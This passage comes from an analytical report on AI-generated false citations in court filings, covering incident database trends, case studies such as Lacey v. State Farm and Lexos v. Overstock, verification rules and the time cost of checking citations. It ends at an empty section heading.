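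However, much of the decline could be due to a delay in recording decisions. The quarterly figures appear to follow the date of each decision, which would leave 944 cases from before 2026. Adding the first quarter and a proportionate share of the second gives about 1,630 decisions up to May 17, but the database had only 1,455 on that day, so Charlotin must have added the other 175 or so later. If a similar number of recent decisions was still missing in November, the rate has fallen only slightly, from 5.1 decisions a day in the first quarter to 4.8 in the second and about 4.6 since July.

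### Where the cases come from

The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in the October file, or 68%. In June 2026 Canada came second with 173, followed by Australia with 74 and Britain with 59, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there, so the ranking partly reflects how easy decisions are to find.

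Counts of British cases also vary by source. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). It counted undisclosed AI use and AI-generated witness statements as well as false citations.

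### Who files them

Pfefferkorn and Vaquill analyzed the US entries a year apart, and the table compares their results. Its rows on tools cover only the cases that involved lawyers.

| US entries | October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | October 2026 (Vaquill) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-represented litigants | 160 | 885 |
| Lawyers | 114 | 587 |
| AI tool named | 34 (30%) | 117 (20%) |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model named | 18 | about 57 |
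| Product sold to lawyers named | about 10 | about 30–40 |

Self-represented litigants, people without a lawyer, made up 58% of the cases in the first analysis and 59% in the second. Cases rose more than fivefold among both these litigants and lawyers. Lawyers account for about two in five US cases, even though they are trained and professionally obliged to check the authorities they cite.

Most of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. Of the 129 firms and government offices Pfefferkorn identified in her 114 cases, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 firms had more than 25 lawyers, though two of these had more than 1,000. The filer represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35. The other 15 cases, such as bankruptcy and family matters, fit neither category.

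Small and solo practices dominate the US legal profession, according to Pfefferkorn, so they would account for many of the false-citation cases even if every firm made mistakes at the same rate. These figures therefore do not show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. She does suggest reasons they might make more mistakes, including heavy caseloads and too little support. To test this, researchers would need to know how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file.

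### The tool is usually unknown

Courts rarely establish which tool produced a false citation. Of the 587 lawyer entries in Vaquill's count, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", or 79% in total. Charlotin uses "Implied" for cases such as *Beenshoof v. Chin*, in which the judge could not find a cited decision and appeared to suspect AI, but nobody named a tool.

Products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw and Lexis, appear in roughly 30 to 40 entries, depending on which products count as legal tools. That is 5% to 7% of all lawyer entries, but between a quarter and a third of those that name a tool.

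A product named in an entry did not necessarily cause the error. The entry for *United States v. Burke*, in which a lawyer's motion contained 13 false quotations from case law, names both Westlaw's AI tools and a version of GPT-4.5. Some filers also deny using AI. A former solicitor in England whose submissions cited at least 27 untraceable cases told the court that he had used Google searches instead.

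The number of entries in Charlotin's data can't establish whether specialized legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, although the Straits Times reports that the data suggest they are. ChatGPT would appear more often than CoCounsel if more lawyers used it to draft filings, even if the two made errors at the same rate. Lawyers who pay for a legal database may also find it easier to check their citations. The entries do show that buying a legal product has not always prevented false citations in filings.

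### Misused authority is probably under-recorded

Fabricated citations are the most common error in the records. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misuse of real authorities has a larger share when counted by matter rather than by error, because one filing often contains several kinds of error. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database in October 2026, or 42%, involved a real authority that did not support the point.

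Courts seem to record misrepresented sources mainly when the same filing also contains a more obvious error. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the January copy of Charlotin's database, 47 involved at least one fabrication and 17 involved a misrepresented source. All 17 also involved a fabrication or a false quotation.

This pattern contrasts with the Wollongong assignments, where misreported sources were more common than invented ones. If lawyers' filings contain similar errors, many briefs should cite only real cases but include at least one that does not support the argument. Hardly any such briefs appear in the January sample.

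A misused case is harder to detect than an invented one. It passes a citator check, and Advocate points out that it may come from a related area of law, so a quick skim can seem to confirm it.

Judges also have less reason to blame AI when a filing misuses a real case. Lawyers misread and overstated cases long before ChatGPT, and opposing lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision means. A judge who finds such an error may reject the argument without discussing AI, and the decision then does not qualify for Charlotin's database. By contrast, a nonexistent case often leads a judge to suspect AI even when the filer denies using it.

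The records therefore provide little information about misgrounded answers. This limit also makes the apparent decline in 2026 hard to interpret. If newer tools invent fewer cases but still misstate real ones, the number of recorded incidents could fall even if just as many filings contained errors.

### Who noticed the errors

Charlotin's database has no column for who found the error, so readers can't directly tell what share judges, opponents and filers each caught. The longer notes on individual cases include errors that judges and opponents caught. Charlotin describes an Israeli judge who did not recognize a quotation that a filing attributed to one of her own judgments. She checked the judgment and found that it neither contained the quotation nor addressed the question. In a Mississippi case, the false citations stood out because they fit the plaintiff's argument unusually well compared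 with her other citations.

In other cases, the opposing side caught the false citation. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah appeal, the opposing side showed that a case called *Royer v. Nelson* existed only in ChatGPT's output. In a Florida dispute, the filers withdrew a false citation after the other side challenged it, but didn't explain that it came from AI until the court ordered them to.

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for false citations, because exposing one damages the other side's credibility, but they do not always find them. Judges have admonished lawyers for not reporting their opponents' fake citations, and in at least two cases denied fees or relief to lawyers who had not raised the problem, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). One court warned that without more diligence such errors could "persist undetected" and affect the outcome, according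 to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Judges also miss false citations, and Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes two whose own orders cited non-existent cases.

Filers are the hardest group to assess because a lawyer who finds a false citation in a draft deletes it before any court sees it. The Straits Times describes a rare exception from Louisiana, in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented the original decisions, and the clerk's earlier catch became known only because of those errors.

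### No study of ordinary filings

Researchers could estimate how common false citations are by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, but two searches found no published study that had done this. The nearest substitute is a calculation in Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. Docket Alarm, a database of court records, contains roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, and Charlotin had recorded about 955 US cases with hallucinations at the time, or about one in 41,000.

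Clio, which sells AI tools to lawyers, acknowledges that the true rate is almost certainly higher because the count includes only errors that someone caught. The rate is also calculated over 40 million cases, many of which may involve no AI and no legal argument, and including those cases makes it look lower. Judging how well lawyers check their filings requires knowing the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a false citation.

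Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers use AI in legal research and infers that hallucinations in filings are far more common than the reported cases suggest. This is plausible, but lawyers who use AI in research don't always put its output in a filing. A lawyer may use it to get an overview of a subject and then write the brief from the cases.

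### The same count from careful and careless lawyers

The number of recorded cases depends on four quantities:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share of drafts with a false citation × share of those that filers miss × share of the missed ones that courts notice and write about

Vaquill counted 361 US cases involving lawyers between January and early October 2026. The table shows three hypothetical sets of figures that would each produce about that many cases.

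| | Careful lawyers | Careless lawyers | Less AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted filings | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 72,000 |
| Drafts with a false citation | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Share that filers miss | 1% | 60% | 50% |
| False citations reach the court in | 1,000 filings | 60,000 filings | 1,800 filings |
| Share that courts notice and write about | 36% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 360 | 360 | 360 |

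In the first column, lawyers catch 99% of the faulty drafts, and courts record about a third of the rest. In the second, lawyers catch only 40%, and courts record almost none of the rest. Lawyers in the second column file 60 times as many faulty documents as those in the first, yet the public record is identical. Lawyers in the third column also check poorly, but they use AI so much less that few faulty documents reach the courts.

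The 10% is a reasonable starting point, since it is close to the estimated 13% for drafts by the best release of GPT-4o. The other quantities lack comparable evidence. Even if researchers knew the number of AI-assisted filings and the error rate, the count would give them only the product of the last two shares, so they would still need to know how often courts notice errors to work out how often lawyers miss them.

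A detection rate as low as 0.6% seems unlikely for invented cases in closely contested litigation, because either side or the court can expose them with a quick search. Such a low rate is more plausible for real cases that do not support the argument. The count therefore supports the claim that lawyers remove most invented cases somewhat better than the claim that they catch misused ones, but it does not establish either.

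Charlotin told Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, which uses data up to October 2025, that there were "too many cases to be comfortable". A year later, with far more cases in the database, he told Robert that there were not that many, "all things considered". Both views are defensible because the first concerns the harm in the recorded cases and the second compares the number of cases with the volume of litigation.

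Changes over time are ambiguous in the same way. The rise in 2025 could reflect more AI use, less checking, more alert judges or a more thorough search by Charlotin. The decline in 2026 fits his explanation that the tools have improved, but it could also mean that lawyers check more carefully or that judges no longer write about each false citation.

*How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) lists a proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would make the count of known cases more complete, but it would not reveal errors that courts overlook or how many filings used AI.

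A random sample of filings would reveal some of the overlooked errors, and a matching sample from before ChatGPT would show how many such errors lawyers made without AI. Neither sample would show how many errors lawyers caught before filing. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the original AI drafts with the filed versions.

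## Cases in which several reviewers missed the same errors

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of false citations from AI, a New York federal judge sanctioned the lawyers in June 2023. He attached to his opinion one of the decisions ChatGPT had invented, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a watermark to keep readers from citing it. But according to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the invented decision into their databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited, and took a few days to remove it.

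Later court orders describe in more detail who handled a faulty brief and what each person checked. In the main cases below, at least two people could have caught the errors before filing.

### An outline passed between two firms

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, is unusually well documented because the lawyers had to explain themselves in sworn statements. Jacquelyn Lacey was suing State Farm over its handling of an insurance claim and wanted internal documents that the company said were privileged. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to decide such disputes. Lacey's lawyers, from the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates, had to send him a ten-page brief by noon on April 14, 2025.

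Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, had a trial starting the same day. On April 9 he emailed K&L Gates an outline containing case citations. He had researched it with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision's AI tool and Google's Gemini, but didn't tell his colleagues he had used AI.

An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a brief. He had once worked at Ellis George and assumed someone there had already checked the citations. He verified the cases he added himself from Westlaw. A K&L Gates partner gave high-level comments but didn't check citations, because he presumed Ellis George would do so before filing. Ellis George had agreed to finalize the brief, but Copeland assumed the citation check was already complete.

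About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. Two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations were false. Nobody established which tool was responsible, and Copeland said he might have made mistakes himself when copying out his research.

Wilner wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities in the brief and looked them up to learn more. He couldn't find *Booth v. Allstate* or a long quotation that the brief attributed to *National Steel Products*. He said he had almost put the false material into a judicial order. The two judges in Dechert's account issued orders that contained false material.

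Wilner struck the brief and refused to order State Farm to produce the documents, so the lawyers' mistake harmed their client, Lacey. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 was for his own fees and $5,000 was toward State Farm's legal costs. He called the episode "a collective debacle" and did not penalize any individual lawyer.

### Correcting only the errors that someone had found

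Lacey's lawyers had a second chance to fix the brief. At about 4 p.m. on the day they filed it, Wilner emailed them about *National Steel Products* and *Booth*. Two hours later they filed a new version that replaced both passages, and the associate wrote that the originals had been "inadvertently included". The K&L Gates partner later said he had been confident that the problem was limited to the citations Wilner had raised.

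The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors, or roughly one for every four citations that Wilner had not questioned. Wilner thought that filing it without disclosing the use of AI was perhaps the worst part of the lawyers' conduct. He had not spotted every error either, and his email did not mention *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, the other non-existent case, which the lawyers reported only after he ordered them to review every citation.

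Even careful checks disagreed on the page number of one quotation. The associate said he had confirmed the replacement text for *National Steel Products*. The words were genuine, but the brief placed them on page 489 and Wilner found them on page 483. After the full review, all three lawyers who gave sworn statements said the correct page was 477.

The Louisiana lawyer whose clerk caught fabricated quotations made a similar mistake. He had Claude correct them and filed the result without reading it. He admitted that he had also used Claude to write the brief, according to Agence France-Presse (2026). In both cases, a reader found some of the errors, and the lawyers acted as if there were no others. But a false quotation in an unchecked AI draft is a reason to be more suspicious of the rest, because the same process produced it.

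### Real cases with false quotations

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), every authority the judges questioned was real. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offenses and was appealing the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role. Steven Howe, his court-appointed lawyer, had a staff member upload case documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on that draft for six hours. He used the same process for his reply brief.

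The main brief contained three quotations that did not appear in the sources it cited, and the reply repeated two of them. The main brief also misdescribed two decisions. It said the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did throw out an increase, but because of how the trial court had counted participants. The defendant there had conceded that he directed and supervised others, the point that the brief said lacked evidence.

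Checking only that the cases existed would have found nothing wrong, but anyone who opened *Washington* and read the result would have seen the problem. Howe admitted that he had not adequately reviewed the draft, and his six hours of work show that a lawyer can spend a long time editing AI text without verifying it.

The judges first suspected AI because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The file's metadata also listed CoCounsel as the author, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. The judges found the false quotations when they reviewed the briefs, so they might have caught them whatever the file was called. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* dates the main brief to October 21, 2025, and the court did not demand an explanation until February 23, 2026. The opinion does not mention any objection from the prosecution in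 those four months.

The Sixth Circuit removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and sent its opinion to the authorities that could discipline him. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

*Farris* is important evidence about legal research tools because Howe conceded that the false quotations came from CoCounsel, a current product with access to a legal database. The error about *Washington* also resembles those that Magesh and colleagues found in Westlaw's older tool, which sometimes stated the opposite of what a court had decided. But the case concerns only one lawyer's briefs, so it is not evidence of how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes.

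### Five signatures and no citation check

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.*, a 2026 patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed the faulty briefs, and none of them had checked the citations.

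Overstock wanted the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image". Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, drafted the response and twice asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. The second time, he told it to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion, with supporting case law.

The judge, Julie Robinson, listed eleven problems with the authorities cited in the response. One case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist. Most of the other problems were invented quotations from real cases or misstatements of their holdings. For example, the brief quoted *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* as saying that courts should not exclude experts simply for applying an incorrect claim construction (a court's interpretation of a patent). The quotation was invented, and the appeals court in that case had approved the exclusion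 of expert evidence for exactly that reason. Some of the false material also appeared in a second brief filed the same day.

| Lawyer | Role | Work on the response before filing | Sanction besides public admonishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seth | Co-counsel and main author | Used ChatGPT and did not check its citations | $5,000 fine and removal from the case |
| Doell | Associate at the lead firm | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | None |
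| Joe | Lead lawyer and head of the firm | Did not read it | $3,000 fine |
| Kula | Senior lawyer at the same firm | Did not read it | $3,000 fine |
| Cooper | Local counsel in Kansas | Read it on the day it was due but did not check citations | $1,000 fine |

The associate's reading added little protection because his superiors did not expect him to question the work of a far more experienced lawyer. Robinson found that they had put him in an "untenable position".

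Cooper's account best shows how false citations look to a reader. As local counsel, he had to sign and file the briefs because the other lawyers were from outside Kansas. He read them in full and said that none of the quotations or citations drew his attention. He had noticed and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier filing in the same case, but most of the false citations had the right format. One lawyer's recollection is limited evidence, but it fits the theory that false citations go unnoticed because they look normal.

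Overstock found the errors and attached a table of them to its reply. Eight days later, Lexos asked to correct its response. Robinson still did not learn of the problem for several months, because the court's docket entries did not mention it. When she reached the motion in December 2025, she let Lexos delete the false material but not replace it. That left the response with only three of its original case citations, none of which addressed the specific dispute.

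Seth told the court that people wrote roughly 95% of the brief. Robinson rejected this defense because the brief's specific legal support had come from ChatGPT. The share of AI-written text is a poor measure of how much checking a brief needs, because the whole argument can rest on a few false authorities.

### False citations from both sides

Opposing lawyers exposed the errors in *Lexos*, but both sides filed false citations in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Tom Withers, a lawyer, had sued the city over unpaid legal fees. Each side had one lawyer from outside Mississippi and one local lawyer.

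According to an article on Mondaq, Withers's lawyer from Louisiana had used an AI tool called First Drafts, and the city's lawyer from Texas had used her firm's own research tool, which was not designed for Mississippi law. Neither of them verified the results, and neither local lawyer checked the out-of-state filings.

Judge Sharion Aycock raised the matter herself in December 2025. Both legal teams then filed corrections, and she held a hearing in January, according to News From The States. The Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) quotes her criticizing lawyers for "blindly relying on technology". In her sanctions order of June 8, 2026, she removed all four lawyers from the case. She fined the two out-of-state lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from practicing in her district for two years. The local lawyers had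 to pay $1,000 each. Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubber-stamp", according to 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial*.

None of these accounts describes either team in *Withers* exposing the other's false citations, although each had a reason to look for them. A lawyer who doesn't open her own sources may not open her opponent's either, so each side can miss the other's errors for the same reason.

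### Firms that had rules about AI

Several of these firms already had rules about AI. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using tools such as CoCounsel until they completed training on them. The two K&L Gates lawyers who gave statements in *Lacey* did not have access, and the associate said he had never used AI for legal research. The lead firm in *Lexos* banned AI for writing court documents. In both cases, the false citations came from a lawyer at another firm, whom the policy did not cover.

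Robinson concluded that a ban without training, enforcement or a verification procedure was not enough, especially for a firm that files briefs with outside lawyers. She ordered the head of the firm to set up procedures to ensure that the authority in its filings was accurate. Cooper's firm was already preparing a more direct solution, a rule that its lawyers must check every citation themselves when they act as local counsel. This check would catch false citations from any source, including those a person made up or miscopied.

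In *Withers*, the Texas lawyer ignored her firm's policy on its AI tool. Copeland had learned about CoCounsel at a training session his firm ran, had read the California State Bar's guidance on AI, and knew he had a duty to double-check his sources. Training and a written policy may reduce such mistakes, but neither ensures that anyone checks a particular brief.

### How the lawyers explained their mistakes

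Many of the lawyers said they were short of time. Copeland was preparing for trial, and Seth's mother and aunt were in the hospital and later died. In a lawsuit over mass federal layoffs, a motion contained false quotations. A partner at another firm said he had used Claude to draft it because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026).

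Time pressure can explain why a lawyer uses AI, but it is a weaker explanation for filing the output unchecked. Robinson sympathized with Seth but said he could have asked a colleague for help or requested more time. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a court reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a former government lawyer, for submitting fabricated quotations and misstated holdings from an unverified AI draft. Renfer said he had panicked after overwriting his own draft. According to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*, the judge didn't believe him because he had discovered the loss eight days before the deadline and filed the brief the next day.

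Other reviewers had trusted a colleague. Both K&L Gates lawyers said their long experience with Copeland gave them no reason to doubt his citations. In a Washington, D.C., case, a lawyer said he had reviewed a colleague's brief but "had no reason to know or suspect" that its citations were false, according to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case*. The judge had found problems with all nine citations. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, a lawyer said he had left the citation checking to his co-counsel, although both had signed the brief.

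This trust was partly reasonable because a colleague with a good record had probably cited real cases for years, but that record is a poor guide to the accuracy of citations supplied by AI. In *Lacey* and *Lexos*, the reviewers did not know that the drafter had used AI, so they had no reason to trust the citations less. Disclosure would have helped them, but not Howe, who knew where his draft came from.

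A false citation can also accompany a correct statement of law. Lacey's lawyers said the invented *Booth* decision stated a correct legal principle, and the Texas lawyer in *Withers* said the same of her non-existent cases. The judges did not accept this as an excuse, but it suggests another reason reviewers missed the errors. A lawyer who knows the field may recognize the principle, agree with it and see no need to open the case.

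Some lawyers said they had not understood the technology. Howe was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, and Seth called himself a novice. The Louisiana lawyer in *Withers* said she had not known that AI could invent cases. Two months after the hearing, a bankruptcy court sanctioned her for citing non-existent authorities in two other filings. In February 2026, Chief Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit ruled on another brief with unsupported quotations and citations. She wrote, in a passage quoted by Mondaq, that if ignorance of these risks had ever been an excuse, it no longer was (Elrod, 2026).

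These explanations are weak evidence of what went wrong. The lawyers gave them while facing sanctions, so they had a reason to describe an honest oversight rather than indifference. Some were also inconsistent. Seth said he had only just become fully aware of AI hallucinations, but also that he had intended to check the citations before filing. Automation bias may also have contributed, and people can be unaware of its effect on them.

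### Why these cases cannot show how often review works

Like other court records, these orders omit errors that lawyers removed before filing. The same firms may have caught many similar errors in other briefs, or none, so the cases show how review can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

These cases also provide little evidence about how well lawyers detect errors when they check properly, because most of the reviewers never opened the sources. Several who did found errors quickly. Wilner questioned two authorities within about four hours of the filing deadline, and Lacey's lawyers produced a much longer list within three days of Wilner's order to check everything. The disagreement over the page number in *National Steel Products* is the main sign that an actual check could still miss a mistake.

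The number of reviewers is a poor measure of protection because some reviewers may not check the citations. If three people each independently caught 80% of false citations, fewer than 1% would get past all of them (0.2³ = 0.8%), but that calculation assumes all three check. In *Lexos*, five people signed and nobody checked. In *Lacey*, involving more people may have made checking less likely, because each could assume someone else had done it.

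## What a full check costs and who pays for it

Any one of the five lawyers who signed the *Lexos* briefs could have found the false citations by opening the cited cases. This may take more time than drafting with AI saves. When lawyers skip the check, opponents and judges have to do it.

### What the rules require

Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry but doesn't specify how many sources a lawyer must open. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association advised that the amount of review AI output needs depends on the tool and the task.

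*From Process to Evidence* (2026) says a lawyer must check whatever she can verify independently, such as whether a cited case exists. If checking takes a lot of work, she can decline the task, do it without AI, or use AI only for the parts she can check. She can also check everything, even if that means redoing the work, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. She cannot rely on the tool without any review. Some courts quote Ronald Reagan's "trust, but verify", according to White & Case's *Verify, guide, train* (2026). *From Process to Evidence* instead treats verification as a substitute for trust, because a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it.

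For citations in court filings, at least one appeals court allows much less discretion. In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), a lawyer filed an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. The court said that no filing should contain any citation, from AI or any other source, that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified". That rules out checking only a sample and, read literally, relying on a colleague's check, as the lawyers in *Lacey* thought they were doing.

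In February 2026, Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) ordered anyone who used generative AI for a filing to disclose it on the document and certify that they had independently verified all facts, legal authority and citations. Other Florida circuits adopted their own versions. In May, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026) replaced these local requirements with one statewide rule, effective June 15. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", and local courts can no longer require their own AI disclosures or certifications.

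The statewide rule covers errors from any source, including a lawyer's own typing, but judges and opponents lose a signal about which filings need a closer look. It is also stricter in one way. A signer vouches for a document's "good grounds" only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the new clause about authorities has no such qualification, so an honest mistake could breach it. Judges can still choose whether to impose a sanction. It is less clear whether a real case with the right name and page is "accurately cited" if it doesn't support the argument.

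### The six steps of a check

A full check of one citation has six steps, which run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Step | What the lawyer does | Errors it catches | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Looks up the citation | Non-existent citation | A case database |
| Name | Compares the name with the case found there | Mismatched name | A case database |
| Quotation | Searches the opinion for the quoted words | Verbatim misquote | The full text |
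| Pincite | Turns to the cited page | Incorrect pincite | Text with official page numbers |
| Support | Reads what the court decided and why | Misrepresented content, reversed holdings, a party's argument presented as the court's | Time and legal knowledge |
| Current validity | Looks up the case's later history | Overruled or reversed authority | A citator |

Different checks would have caught different errors in the *Noland* briefs. *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual* appears not to exist, so a lookup would have exposed it. The lawyer also quoted a real case, *Heckert v. MacDonald*, on "frivolous litigation tactics". A text search would have shown that neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in the opinion. He cited *Schimmel v. Levin* on the purpose of a rule about summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial. He would have had to open the opinion to find that it never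 mentions summary judgment.

Checking the case name takes a separate step because a citation can point to a real case other than the one named. In a drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues, a model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*.

The six steps together cover only what the draft cites. If a statement has no citation, the lawyer has to find authority for it herself. She also has to consider whether the tool left out an important case, because checking the existing citations will not reveal that.

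### Why checking a sample is not enough

ChatGPT makes enough citation errors that lawyers need to check every citation in its drafts. The best release of GPT-4o cited a non-existent or misnamed case 1.23% of the time, and GPT-5.1 6.57% of the time. If errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has a 31% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lower rate (1 − 0.9877³⁰) and an 87% chance at the higher one (1 − 0.9343³⁰). At the higher rate, a brief that long would contain about two on average. These figures leave out misquotations and misrepresented holdings, so the chance of an error of any kind is greater.

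Checking a sample of citations can show a lawyer that a draft is unreliable, but she has to check every citation to rule out false ones. If two of a brief's 30 citations are false and she checks ten at random, she will miss both 44% of the time (20/30 × 19/29) and find both only 10% of the time (10/30 × 9/29). Even if she checks 29, there is a 7% chance that the remaining one is false.

False citations probably cluster in particular drafts, which makes a sample more useful as a warning. If six of the 30 citations are false, a random check of ten misses all of them only about 7% of the time. But a lawyer who finds a false citation then has to check the rest, which Lacey's lawyers did not do when they corrected their brief.

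A lawyer who checks every citation can still miss false ones. At GPT-5.1's rate of false citations, a lawyer who checks all 30 citations in a brief and catches 95% of the false ones would still file a brief with at least one false citation about 9% of the time.

### When checking cancels out the time saved

AI saves time on a brief only if the drafting time saved exceeds the number of citations multiplied by the extra minutes spent checking each one. Students in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues saved 12% to 37% of their time on five of six assignments. The example below assumes that a 30-citation brief takes ten hours without AI and that AI saves three of those hours. The minutes per citation are also assumptions.

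| Extra checking per citation | Total extra checking | Net effect on a ten-hour brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes (existence and name) | 1 hour | Saves 2 hours |
| 6 minutes | 3 hours | Breaks even |
| 15 minutes (all six steps) | 7.5 hours | Costs 4.5 hours |

The students' time savings already account for whatever checking they did, so only checking beyond that would add time. Their assignments also differed from a brief with 30 citations, and they reported their own times.

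Under hourly billing, the client pays for the check, while a lawyer on a fixed fee does it for no extra pay. A columnist in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) reports that people regularly ask when AI will take 20% off their legal bills. On the ten-hour brief, a 20% discount would use up two of the three hours saved, leaving only two minutes of extra checking per citation, which is enough to look up each case but not to read it.

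### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that as AI makes legal work more efficient, lawyers have a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible.

Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, bases the argument on three premises: AI models have no grasp of whether a statement is true, users cannot see how a model reached its answer, and lawyers must stand behind everything they produce. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he concludes that lawyers must "exhaustively verify" the output, though he calls the paradox a hypothesis. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he doesn't think automated checkers solve the problem, because they may have the same flaws.

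He cites the 17% to 33% hallucination rates from the Stanford audit. Those rates are a good reason to check, but the hypothesis depends on how long checking takes, which they don't measure.

The main objection is that lawyers have to read the cases they cite anyway. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and drafts by partners. On this view, AI changes when lawyers verify, but they have to verify with or without it. The critique also points out that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to check than cases found in other ways.

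A reader who has practiced for more than 30 years replied that the extra time is obvious when a case doesn't exist. A lawyer can search for it for a long time without being sure that she has looked everywhere, a problem that textbooks and citators don't create. The break-even formula suggests that this extra time is usually modest. Suppose the lawyer spends two minutes looking up each of the 30 citations and would have read the genuine cases with or without AI. The lookups take an hour, which leaves two hours of the time saved. If two citations are false, she would have to spend an hour chasing and replacing each one to use up those two hours.

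Some false citations could take that long. A model may invent a case because no real case supports the point, and the lawyer then has to rebuild that part of the argument. But Yuvaraj's conclusion seems too strong as a general rule for lawyers who read their authorities anyway.

Slaw's critique also says that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, and instead reuse citations from old templates or trust the summaries that publishers print above opinions. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that lawyers verify everything. The reader, who practices in the UK, said he had never seen this habit in his career. If the critique is right, a full check would take those lawyers many extra hours, but courts required that reading before AI, so AI did not create the work.

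The trial by Schwarcz and colleagues provides some evidence against the paradox. Students using Vincent AI saved time without submitting more hallucinations than students without AI, though the counts were small.

A tool that finds an authority the lawyer overlooked may also be worth using even if it saves no time. In the Vals comparison, the AI products covered some points that the lawyers left out. Yuvaraj's hypothesis is stronger where the lawyer would otherwise have relied on cases she already knew, because every unfamiliar case the tool suggests then gives her more to read.

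He is also right that the amount of checking can grow. Newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document, and Liu and colleagues point to Cheng-chi Chang's argument that cheaper drafting will lead people to file more documents. If so, total checking across the legal system could rise even as each brief takes less time to write.

### What lawyers say about checking

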